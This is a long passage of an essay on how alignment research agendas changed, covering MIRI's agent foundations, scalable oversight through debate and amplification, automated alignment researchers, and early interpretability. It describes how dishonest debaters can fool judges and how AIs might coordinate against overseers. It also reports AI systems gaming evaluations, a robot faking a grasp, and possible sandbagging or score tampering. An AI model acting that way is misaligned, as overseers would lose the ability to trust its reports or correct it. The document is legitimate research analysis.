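A logical inductor forms beliefs but does not act, which is the larger gap for alignment. Someone might try to build an agent from one by having traders bet on the outcome of each action. But if the agent never takes the $10, every bet on the outcome of taking it is cancelled, so no trader loses money on a bad price and nothing corrects it. The old difficulty about choices therefore remains. The theory also does not cover what an agent should want, or why it should let anyone switch it off. By Laudan's measure, logical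 induction is a clear success, since it solved a conceptual problem that others had recognised for decades. It supplied one part of the groundwork that Soares and Fallenstein had asked for, but the other parts did not follow.

### Secret engineering, then policy

In 2017 MIRI made its main focus a new group of projects that involved much more engineering than agent foundations, which continued on a smaller scale. MIRI kept new results private by default, for fear that they would help others build dangerous AI sooner. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the push begun in 2017 "has, at this point, largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. This verdict on the engineering work came more than three years before the one on agent foundations.

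Outsiders could not tell whether the secret projects still served the founding goal. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) says he thinks, contrary to some at MIRI, that secret research goes much more slowly because it lacks feedback. He also recalls an assumption at MIRI that if someone came up with something good enough, something would happen, though it was never clear to him what.

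MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, chose one in 2023, and announced it in January 2024. It would try to persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and explain its reasons to the public. Research would continue, but probably as a lower priority than either.

MIRI's leaders gave two main reasons. They had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that general AI would arrive in nine years. The leaders had also found the public and policymakers more willing to listen than they expected, especially after ChatGPT and an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* magazine. One staff member dissented in the announcement itself, arguing that in the medium to long term MIRI had more to offer through research.

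The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June. MIRI (2024) explained in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, doubted that such work would yield "significant results within the relevant timeframes". Senior staff had considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it operate as a separate group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funds. They decided against both, but praised the team's "stellar work".

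Money doesn't explain the decision, though it partly explains the American fusion programme's change in 1996. Late in 2024, MIRI reported that it had spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 and expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. It was using its funds to grow in other directions. Harlan Stewart, a member of the communications team, described plans to expand that team considerably and start another on the technical side of AI governance.

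Lack of time doesn't fully explain it either. One reader of the newsletter asked why an organisation that wanted a pause in AI would drop the research that a pause would make time for. A MIRI employee answered that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and might sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations "in particular". Soares and Yudkowsky also hold that people should not attempt to align such systems with humanity's present abilities. They would rather use a pause to enhance human intelligence and let the smarter people work on alignment. Their position is consistent, but it means that they doubted both the schedule and the work itself, or at least anyone's present ability to do it.

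MIRI still regards alignment as unsolved and says that its own research and the field's have gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It considers an extinction-scale catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspend work on the most advanced systems. Yudkowsky and Soares made this case in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report that the book became a bestseller and that a congressman held it up in the House the following January. These are signs of attention, but the aim MIRI adopted in 2023 was an international halt.

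### Who carries on the work

Demski kept his research programme after losing his job. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue with roughly what he was doing. He still works on tiling, which he now describes as the question of when one intelligence can trust another. He wants to know when AI systems will preserve their own safety-relevant properties as they change themselves, and when people can justifiably trust an AI. In the discussion below *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he explains that the hard part is trust rather than copying, because the other intelligence may be cleverer than you and you cannot predict it in detail. You therefore have to rely on general principles, such as an understanding of its goals.

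The first ILIAD conference, on theoretical approaches to alignment, took place in Berkeley two months after the agent foundations team left MIRI, and a second followed in August 2025. The first programme covered agent foundations and other subjects, including *singular learning theory*, which uses geometry to study how neural networks learn. Some people now use "agent foundations" for any research on the basis of agency, while others use it only for MIRI's original problems. The term "string theory" broadened in a similar way.

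In 2025, the independent researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell published a theorem about whether two minds can share concepts. They considered two agents that predict the same observations equally well but explain them with different hidden variables, and asked when one agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the other's, so that translation is possible. They gave two conditions: different parts of the data must be independent of one another once the variable is known, and the variable must be recoverable even if some of the data are missing. The bias of a coin meets both, at least approximately. Given the bias, the first thousand tosses don't help predict the next thousand, and either thousand is enough to estimate the bias. If human concepts such as "tree" or "person" meet these conditions, an AI's internal description of the world should contain something that corresponds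 to them. It is much less clear whether human values meet the conditions.

Vanessa Kosoy, an Israeli mathematician, has developed *infra-Bayesianism* with several colleagues. It addresses the problem that an agent is too small to model its world completely and correctly. The agent works with sets of probability distributions, each set describing only part of what might happen, and chooses the action with the best worst case. ALTER (2024), an Israeli non-profit that had housed some of this research, reported that the research was continuing and becoming fully separate from the organisation.

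*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the Causal Incentives Working Group, which does related work, among Google DeepMind's safety teams. Two of its members, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, proved with colleagues in 2025 that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals, each taking many steps, must have learned a model of its environment. They also showed how to extract that model from the agent's choices. They offer the agent a choice between two goals, making an event happen at most k times in n attempts or making it happen more than k times. A competent agent will pursue whichever is more likely, so the value of k at which it switches reveals the probability it assigns to the event. The proof assumes that the agent can observe its environment completely. Unlike most of MIRI's results, it applies to trained neural networks as well as to agents designed on paper.

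Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and now a research fellow at Astera, did not come from MIRI's programme, but his yearly reviews show with unusual candour how one researcher has tried to hold on to a goal. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) says the main threat he is preparing for has not changed since 2019. He thinks much of human intelligence comes from one powerful learning algorithm in the brain, and that someone will eventually understand or reinvent it. AI built that way would learn from rewards, and nobody knows which rewards would make it safe. He wants an answer to be in the literature by the time its developers look for one.

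In 2024, Byrnes worked mainly on human social instincts, such as compassion, and made a lot of progress, according to that year's *My AGI safety research*. He then decided that more neuroscience would bring diminishing returns and turned to alignment itself. The 2025 edition compares the change to going from zipping down a street to wading through waist-deep mud. Neuroscience questions come with plenty of experimental evidence, while the AI he worries about does not exist yet. Byrnes noticed and resisted the temptation to stay with the easier questions, which leads to goal displacement.

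Byrnes has two rough plans. Developers could give an AI a good desire and hope that it survives, but the AI's concepts may shift as it learns, changing what the desire means. Alternatively, they could base the AI's rewards on human social instincts, but those instincts may produce decent behaviour only in beings that think at human speed and live among others of similar power. Byrnes considers the problems with both plans severe and perhaps insoluble. His stated aim for 2026 was to make progress on either solving the problem or proving that it has no solution.

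Byrnes may have chosen the wrong threat to focus on. In 2025 he guessed that language models would level off before reaching what he calls general AI, but conceded that they were still improving. They have kept improving since. He did, however, publish an essay in August 2026 on four ways training can make a language model misaligned.

### Failure, or too little time

The case that the agenda failed is straightforward. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory ready before very capable AI existed. Such systems now exist, and nobody used the theory to build or align them. The problems of self-trust, choice and corrigibility still have no generally accepted solutions. The people with the most reason to favour the programme have also stopped supporting it.

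Critics also say that MIRI studied the wrong kind of machine. Its papers describe agents that search for proofs or pursue goals someone has written down, while today's systems are trained neural networks. MIRI's defenders reply that its argument never depended on how people would build AI. They say that if nobody can describe a safe agent even when free to specify every part of it, a network that nobody fully understands can only be harder to make safe. This is a good reason to expect alignment to be difficult, but a weaker reason to expect a theory of ideal agents to help, because one would still have to show that trained networks resemble those agents in the ways that matter.

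Others think the research was sound but had too little time. One MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, called the agent foundations team a clear success for its period because many of its ideas became basic to later discussions of agency. A small group worked on these problems for about a decade, which is short by the standards of proof theory or string theory. Some supporters of the wider field agree with Soares and Yudkowsky that the projects MIRI was funding had poor prospects, but see more promise in related projects, such as Wentworth's.

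The two judgements are compatible on the deadline, since a theory can be sound and still arrive too late. They conflict over whether more time would have helped. Logical induction is evidence that it might have, because a few people found a good answer to an old question within about three years of MIRI's turn to research. The obstacle to choice is evidence against this, since it was already familiar in 2013 and logical induction did not remove it.

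AI may now reduce the time that this kind of research takes. In 2024 one supporter wanted the team to stay together so that it would be ready when AI could assist with the work. Given what AI can now do in mathematics, it may soon produce many of the proofs theorists need. But Demski thinks the bottleneck is confusion about concepts, including human values. Garrabrant and colleagues had to think of the market before they could prove anything about it, and using AI to prove theorems about a badly chosen definition will save little time.

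AI itself is the closest match among the older cases, since engineers did without the precise description of intelligence that the Dartmouth founders had wanted. MIRI tried to supply part of that description in advance, for the sake of safety, but progress with larger networks outpaced that work too.

Like O'Connor's search for a new cause, the 2024 change was a deliberate decision by an organisation's leaders. It counts as refocusing because MIRI announced it, gave reasons drawn from its own experience and kept the ultimate purpose that the research was meant to serve. But O'Connor kept his organisation together by finding it a new disease, whereas MIRI parted with the researchers, who continued working on the same problems and had to look for new employers. By August 2024, a little over a month after losing his post, Demski was asking readers to fund his work through monthly subscriptions.

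## Scalable oversight, 2016 to 2026

While MIRI's researchers studied idealized, theoretical agents, other alignment researchers, mostly at OpenAI and later at DeepMind and Anthropic, studied systems that learn from rewards. They asked how people could reward these systems correctly once the work became too hard for people to judge. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues named this problem *scalable oversight* in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in June 2016. Their example was a cleaning robot whose owner could judge its work properly by inspecting the whole office but only has time to glance at the floor.

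More time would solve the robot owner's problem. Paul Christiano, one of the six, was also thinking about work that a person couldn't judge however long they inspected it. The field's founding goal came from this harder problem: to find a training signal that stays trustworthy when people can't check the AI's work. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a later talk, gives the example of an AI that writes a long report on public policy for someone who doesn't understand the science behind it.

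Human feedback, the usual training signal, can fail even on simple tasks. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. A second network learned to predict these choices, and the robots learned to earn high predicted scores. One robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping the object. The training method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, later became a standard way to train chatbots.

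### Splitting questions into smaller ones

Christiano's proposal, *iterated amplification*, uses the AI's help to make its human supervisor more capable:

1. A person receives a question that is too hard to answer alone and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current AI answer the easier questions, and the person combines their answers.
3. The AI trains to give the combined answer directly, without the intermediate steps.
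4. The improved AI helps the person with harder questions, and the process repeats.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a similar way. Its search through possible moves usually found a better move than its network's first guess, so the network trained on the results of the search, which made the next search better.

Amplification works only if hard questions break into pieces that people can handle, and if small errors don't build up from round to round. Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei tested it in 2018 on five computing problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. A short program, instead of a person, split each question by a fixed rule. For example, the distance from A to B is one more than the shortest distance to B from any of A's neighbours. The AI learned the tasks about as well as one trained on the correct answers, with moderately more training. This showed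 that amplification could work when someone already knew how to split the questions.

Ought, a San Francisco non-profit led by Andreas Stuhlmüller, studied whether people could split problems into smaller tasks, an idea it called *factored cognition*. In one 2019 experiment, programmers took ten-minute turns on a mathematical puzzle, using only the notes and code that earlier participants had left. Such experiments were slow. As language models improved, Ought used them in place of the human participants and built Elicit, a research assistant that finds scientific papers and extracts their results.

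Ought openly defended the move, arguing that people should supervise the steps an AI takes as well as the final result, and that a useful product would show whether this approach could compete with other ways of building AI. Elicit became an independent company in September 2023. Ought tied this refocusing to its founding goal, but the tie is loose because a customer can check Elicit's summary against the source paper, whereas Christiano wanted a way to supervise answers that nobody could check.

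### Letting two AIs argue

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two copies of an AI give different answers to a question and take turns arguing before a human judge, and the winner gets the reward. The judge may be unable to answer the question, but each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, and the argument should narrow until it reaches something the judge can check.

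"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) proposed that two AIs argue against each other before a human judge, and supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. If a single AI presents an answer with evidence, a judge who can carry out any quick calculation can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, which most theorists believe is a much larger class. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation takes.

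Debate reaches this far because one can write any PSPACE problem as a claim of the form

there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ … such that C(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) holds,

where C is easy to check. A claim that White can force a win in a board game has this form, with the x's as moves. The debater defending the claim chooses x₁, x₃ and so on, and the opponent chooses the others. If the claim is true, the defender always has a choice that keeps it true. If it is false, the opponent always has a choice that keeps it false. The judge checks C once, at the end.

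The theorem assumes perfect play, which may take more computation than any real machine has. For ordinary debaters, Irving and his co-authors relied on a conjecture that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In their one experiment, the judge was a small network that saw only six pixels of each image of a handwritten digit. It named the right digit 59 percent of the time when the pixels were random, and 89 percent when two debaters who could see the whole image chose them.

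Beth Barnes, whom Irving hired at OpenAI, then tested debate on people. Two debaters argued over the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who didn't know it. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Barnes kept finding and fixing flaws in the rules until she reached one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could produce a long, plausible argument containing an error that neither side could locate. If the dishonest debater asked where the error was, the honest one could say only that there must be one somewhere.

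Barnes and Christiano described these *obfuscated arguments* in 2020. A standard illustration uses a 300-digit number N. A quick test can show that N is not prime, but finding its divisors may be beyond any computer. A liar who claims that N is prime can split the possible divisors into two ranges and say that neither contains a divisor. The opponent knows that one of these statements is false but has to say which. It takes about 500 halvings to reach a single candidate that the judge can test by division, and an opponent who guesses each time will almost certainly choose a wrong range before then. In this example the opponent could show the judge the quick test instead, but many arguments offer no such shortcut.

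This failure is more serious than a badly designed experiment, because the conjecture about lying was the main reason to trust debate between real machines. But the obstacle is less final than Gödel's theorems were for Hilbert, because it applies to particular sets of rules and researchers can still look for better ones.

### Testing with readers who could not see the text

A more basic difficulty was how to test oversight of superhuman work before any existed. Researchers used a proxy task, later known as *sandwiching*, that Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, had suggested in 2021. A non-expert supervises a model on questions that the non-expert can't answer but an expert can, and the expert then checks the results.

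The debate studies created a gap between debaters and judges by hiding information from the judges. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University used questions about long stories. Experienced human debaters had read the story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate, and 74 percent of the time after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In an earlier study with a similar design, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short written arguments for each side did not help readers.

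In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges reached 88 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent without help. Weaker models acting as judges reached 76 percent, compared with 48 percent. Judges also became more accurate as the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, as the theory requires. However, the team automatically checked quotations against the story, so debaters could not invent evidence.

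Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks that year, including mathematics and coding. Debate again worked better than a single adviser, but it clearly improved on a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Not having read a story is different from being unable to follow a proof, so the large gains in the reading studies are weak evidence about whether debate can meet the founding goal. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about debates between AIs with a human judge, describes such research as a fork of the 2018 ideas and warns that "debate" can mean several things in AI safety.

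### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. They set out to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, using 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. They first aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and have many copies of it work on the remaining problems.

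This plan required less of oversight. People would need to supervise a human-level automated researcher, which would then help them supervise its successors. The plan assumes that people can check alignment research. Leike said at the time that there had never been good reason to expect amplification or debate to scale indefinitely, and that he did not expect obfuscated arguments to be a serious obstacle for a while on the tasks he cared about most, such as alignment research. This was refocusing, because Leike defended the narrower goal in public and explained how it served the original one.

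The team's best-known paper, by Collin Burns and colleagues, appeared in December 2023 and asked what happens if the supervisor stays weak. They trained a small model on correct answers and used its own, often mistaken, answers to train a larger one. They measured the *performance gap recovered*,

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor),

where the ceiling is the score of the larger model when it trains on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the PGR is 50 percent. This *weak-to-strong generalization* can happen because the large model already has relevant knowledge, which even faulty labels may bring out.

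When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, simple training recovered about half the performance gap between the two on language tasks. A modified method that rewarded GPT-4 for keeping its own confident answers recovered nearly 80 percent. Simple training recovered only about 10 percent on predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, the training signal used in practice. Burns and colleagues also pointed out that human errors might be easier for a future model to imitate than a tiny model's errors were for GPT-4, so the future model could learn to say what its supervisors believe.

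After Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggled for computing power. *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised 20 percent. Its ten months of work had not shown that the goal was out of reach, so the closure resembles the cuts to American fusion research more than the end of Hilbert's programme. Leike joined Anthropic, where he continued to work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research.

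### New rules for debate

Theorists meanwhile returned to the assumption of perfect play. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published debate rules under which an honest debater needs only moderate computation, even against a liar with vastly more. Their proof covers questions answerable by a definite series of steps, with occasional human judgements. It did not solve the problem of arguments whose flaw nobody can find.

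Their *prover-estimator debate* (2025) addresses that problem by changing what the honest side has to do. A prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each a probability without having to say which is false. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim in the same way until it reaches a claim the judge can check.

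In the example of the 300-digit number, suppose the prover divides the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges, exactly one of which contains a divisor of N. An estimator who knows this, but not which range it is, gives each range a 99.9 percent chance of containing none. The prover doesn't know which range it is either, so it can't reliably show that any of these probabilities is wrong, and it can no longer win the debate by confusing its opponent.

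Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win under these rules with about as much computation as its opponent, but only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change its conclusion. A range-by-range argument that N is prime would not qualify, because lowering 1,000 certainties to 99.9 percent each reduces the chance that all hold to about 37 percent, if they are independent. Some true claims may have no stable argument, and nobody knows how many of the claims that matter for safety have one. In 2026 Irving told 80,000 Hours that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

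The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), where Irving was then chief scientist, worked out what else a debate-based approach would need. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton and colleagues, 2025) adds good human input and "exploration guarantees", which would assure developers that the debaters had not missed a much better strategy during training. Jacob Pfau of the same team summarized the problem in a talk that spring, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*: "Existing methods are inadequate for scalable oversight, even ignoring deceptive alignment."

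*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, which Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark published in April 2025, measured how oversight fails as the gap in ability grows. They borrowed the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated D points above another should win a share

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of the points. At a gap of 400, the stronger player should take ten points out of eleven. Engels and colleagues had stronger and weaker language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive and the other to catch it. They then fitted curves showing how a model's skill at each role rises with its general ability.

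"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" (2025) uses curves relating oversight performance to model capability to study chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Even with the best number of links, the estimated chance of success across a gap of 400 Elo points was 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for the party game Mafia, 10 percent for finding a hidden flaw in code and 9.4 percent for a war game. The games are crude and the models were much weaker than today's, so the exact figures matter little. The method is useful because it lets researchers measure oversight at several capability gaps and extrapolate, which the 2018 debate theorem did not allow because it assumed perfect players.

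### Resolution, and Irving's argument with Yudkowsky

In 2026 Irving left government to help found Resolution, a non-profit based in Berkeley. Its founders came from the AISI alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. They planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. The organisation launched as Sequent but changed its name within two weeks, after discovering a start-up called Sequent. Irving has since announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

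Before anyone trains a superintelligence, Resolution's founders want reasons to expect that its good behaviour in tests will continue outside them. One such reason could be an *asymptotic guarantee*, a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough data and training. They don't expect to prove this for neural networks, but they hope to prove it under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. They also combine previously separate subjects. For instance, a debate may have a safe outcome in theory that training never reaches, and they might use learning theory to identify when that happens.

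MIRI had turned from research to policy because its leaders thought time was too short. Resolution's founders also think superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and they call alignment "not on track", but they responded by starting a larger theory group. They stayed outside the AI companies partly because they think research there has collapsed into too few approaches, and partly so that, if they find only obstacles, they can say so loudly.

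Irving defended the plan against Eliezer Yudkowsky for 90 minutes at the third ILIAD conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they began by taking turns stating beliefs, while the listener raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. When Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed how Resolution's work was supposed to help and, at greater length, scalable oversight itself.

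They disagree less about present methods than this suggests. Irving says that nobody can currently prove, even in a simplified setting, that any of the methods in use works at scale. He doubts that good behaviour will simply carry over to smarter systems, and says he and Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, were already arguing about this in 2018 or 2019. At DeepMind he helped train a model called Sparrow that reliably avoided racist remarks when answering factual questions. After the team also trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving also thinks AI developers should slow down now.

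One point of disagreement is whether a better theory can close the gap between systems people can test and systems they can't. Irving thinks an obstacle such as obfuscated arguments is valuable because researchers can write it down, reproduce it on a small scale and look for a training method that avoids it. A large, well-funded group might do this several times before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky has long argued that some problems will appear only once systems are so capable that the first serious mistake is fatal, so finding and fixing them one at a time will not work.

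Another question is whether competing AIs would keep competing. Debate relies on each AI wanting to expose flaws in the other's arguments. In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky argued that sufficiently intelligent systems could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code and behave as one agent, however people tried to set them against each other. He had helped show in 2014 that simple programs can do something like this in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation is harder to achieve in debate because one side's win is the other's loss, so the AIs gain from cooperating only if they want something beyond the reward. A theorem that assumes players want only to win cannot rule out that possibility.

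The remaining question is whether people can recognise a good solution when an AI offers one. In the same essay, Yudkowsky wrote that no AI output could be both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check first. Irving has spent his career looking for ways to check such outputs. If Yudkowsky is right, giving alignment research to AI would not solve the problem, since people would have to judge that research too.

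### Handing the research to AI

The automated researcher that Leike and Sutskever wanted now exists for some problems. In April 2026 Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude the weak-to-strong problem. Each copy began from a slightly different, deliberately vague suggestion, and the copies shared findings and code. Two of the company's researchers had spent seven days improving four of the most promising known methods. Jengar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* that the researchers recovered 23 percent of the performance gap, while the copies of Claude recovered 97 percent in five days for about $18,000.

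The winning methods did not transfer well. The Decoder reports that the best one recovered 94 percent of the gap on new mathematics tasks but 47 percent on code, and that the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried it in production. The copies had also repeatedly tried to manipulate the evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged that it had chosen a problem unusually well suited to automation, because a single number measured success.

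In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and helping with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on small open models, using about half an hour on one processor for each attempt. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.8, where the maximum was 1, scored 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved.

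On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved a benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen. These methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people spent up to eight hours devising their own ideas. Each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had published on one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the AI from a human idea did not help it.

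Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. People could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while passing a check that the model had kept its general abilities. That check was also lenient. Instruction-following fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and the test could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The result shows that AI can search quickly and cheaply among known kinds of training method, but not that it has better ideas than people. The researchers see it as a case for dividing the work between people and AI.

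Chen and colleagues chose these ten failures because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". They contrast them with "hard-to-supervise" tasks, such as scalable oversight itself, where flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's errors pass unnoticed. The method that was supposed to produce a solution to scalable oversight therefore has its best results on problems that don't need one. The study avoids goal drift by saying this plainly, but a reader who sees only the headline result could easily take it as progress on the harder problem.

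In a further experiment, closer to the founding goal, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised Opus's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full training. The score came from automated conversations that test for the ten failures, so it measures what an AI auditor can notice. The auditor might miss these failures in a much stronger model.

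### Work that is worse than it looks

A benchmark can catch an AI that claims success without achieving it, but it is much less useful for catching one that could have done better. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods as cheating, and all the kinds of cheating they describe were attempts to get a higher score or to get an unfair method approved. Most of the flagged methods retrained the same model to try for a lucky result.

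Chen and colleagues add that their AI researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection. They warn that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs.

The founders of Resolution plan to rely heavily on automation, but they are not confident that it will work in time, even if the AI isn't scheming. Choosing which theorem to prove or which experiment to run takes judgement, and they expect some mistakes in this work to be very hard to catch. They hope to screen out false progress by testing theories with experiments and using theory to decide which experiments are worth running.

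This is the 2016 problem again, in the work that was supposed to solve it. A poor result on a hard research question may mean that the idea was bad, that the question was too hard, or that the researcher held back. Someone who asks an AI whether a new kind of debate will work has no benchmark to check the answer against, and may drop a good idea because the AI made it look hopeless.

### Whether the agenda has stalled

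The case for a stall rests on how little has changed since Barnes's experiments. Irving says "None of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale", though he has more reason than most to say otherwise. Today's models also debate badly. Irving reports that their accuracy decays after a couple of exchanges, while people can argue for hours, so experiments still can't test the long debates on which the theory depends. Christiano, now head of the Alignment Research Center and a member of OpenAI's board, is no more confident. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

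The agenda has also narrowed, most clearly inside the companies. Leike wanted oversight good enough for a human-level automated researcher, whereas Anthropic's automated researchers work on failures that already have a test. Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, and hopes AI will find the rest of the answer while improving itself. Each step has a reasonable defence, but together they leave the hardest part to AI systems, and someone will have to judge those systems' research.

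The theory is still advancing. The 2025 rules for debate partly solved a problem that had blocked the field for five years, and their assumptions are explicit. Defenders of debate can now look for stable arguments in a particular subject, which gives critics something specific to test. Irving says that the leading companies all include some form of scalable oversight in their plans, with models helping to supervise their own training. The companies' use of scalable oversight is evidence of demand, but it tells us little about whether the method can be trusted with a superintelligence.

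Narrowing seems to describe the change best, though a small group of theorists is making slow progress on the original goal. They still count results such as the 2025 rules as progress, so their work has not stalled, but they doubt it will be ready in time. Most of the change has been open enough to count as refocusing. It would become drift if companies cited scores on measurable failures as evidence that they could supervise work nobody can check.

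Leike and Sutskever's four-year deadline is July 2027. In November 2026, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down.

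## Mechanistic interpretability, 2020 to 2026

People who cannot judge an AI's answer may still be able to check how the AI reached it. Much of the work on this began in March 2020 with an essay on image-recognition networks by Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI. Olah was one of the six researchers who named the problem of scalable oversight in 2016, and he helped found Anthropic in 2021. He compares the work to reverse engineering software. A programmer who has only a program's machine code can, with enough patience, work out what each part does and write it down in a form people can read.

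The founding goal was to explain the computations of a whole neural network. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes Anthropic's version of this goal as "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". A complete explanation should expose any intention to deceive, even one that tests had missed.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up this goal in December 2025, and Anthropic's team moved away from it a year later. Both teams publicly explained their reasons, so this is the best documented change of goal in alignment research.

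### Features and circuits

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, and passes them to later layers. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents in these numbers, such as a curve in a picture. A *circuit* is a group of connected features that, with the weights connecting them, carries out one part of the computation.

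Olah's group found a simple circuit for recognising cars. One neuron responded to cars, and its strongest connections came from neurons that responded to windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights from the window neuron were positive for the upper part of the image patch and negative for the lower part, and the weights from the wheel neuron were the reverse. So the car neuron responded to windows above wheels. Anyone can read this rule off the weights and test it by changing them.

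Language models are harder to explain. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2, a small early model, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced this behaviour to a circuit of *attention heads*, the units that move information from one word to another. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to suppress "John", and others copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit contained more than two dozen heads, and the explanation left out the rest of the network, even though the task is very simple.

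### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons don't have a single meaning. One neuron in Olah's image network responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations. In a space with thousands of dimensions, an enormous number of directions are nearly at right angles to each other, so the features hardly interfere as long as only a few are active at once.

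A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to recover these directions:

1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer. Each record is a list of numbers, x.
2. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list f, whose entries are zero or positive.
3. It then tries to rebuild x from f. Each entry fᵢ has its own direction dᵢ, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of all the fᵢdᵢ, plus a constant.
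4. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ as small as possible.

The first term in step 4 is the *reconstruction error*. The second penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ideally, each entry of f then stands for one thing a person can name. Researchers identify it by looking at the passages of text that make the entry largest.

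In October 2023 Anthropic used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons in a very small model into more than 4,000 features, including one for DNA sequences and one for legal language. Seven months later the company extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers set it to a high value, Claude responded as if it were the bridge.

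### Why reconstruction error misled researchers

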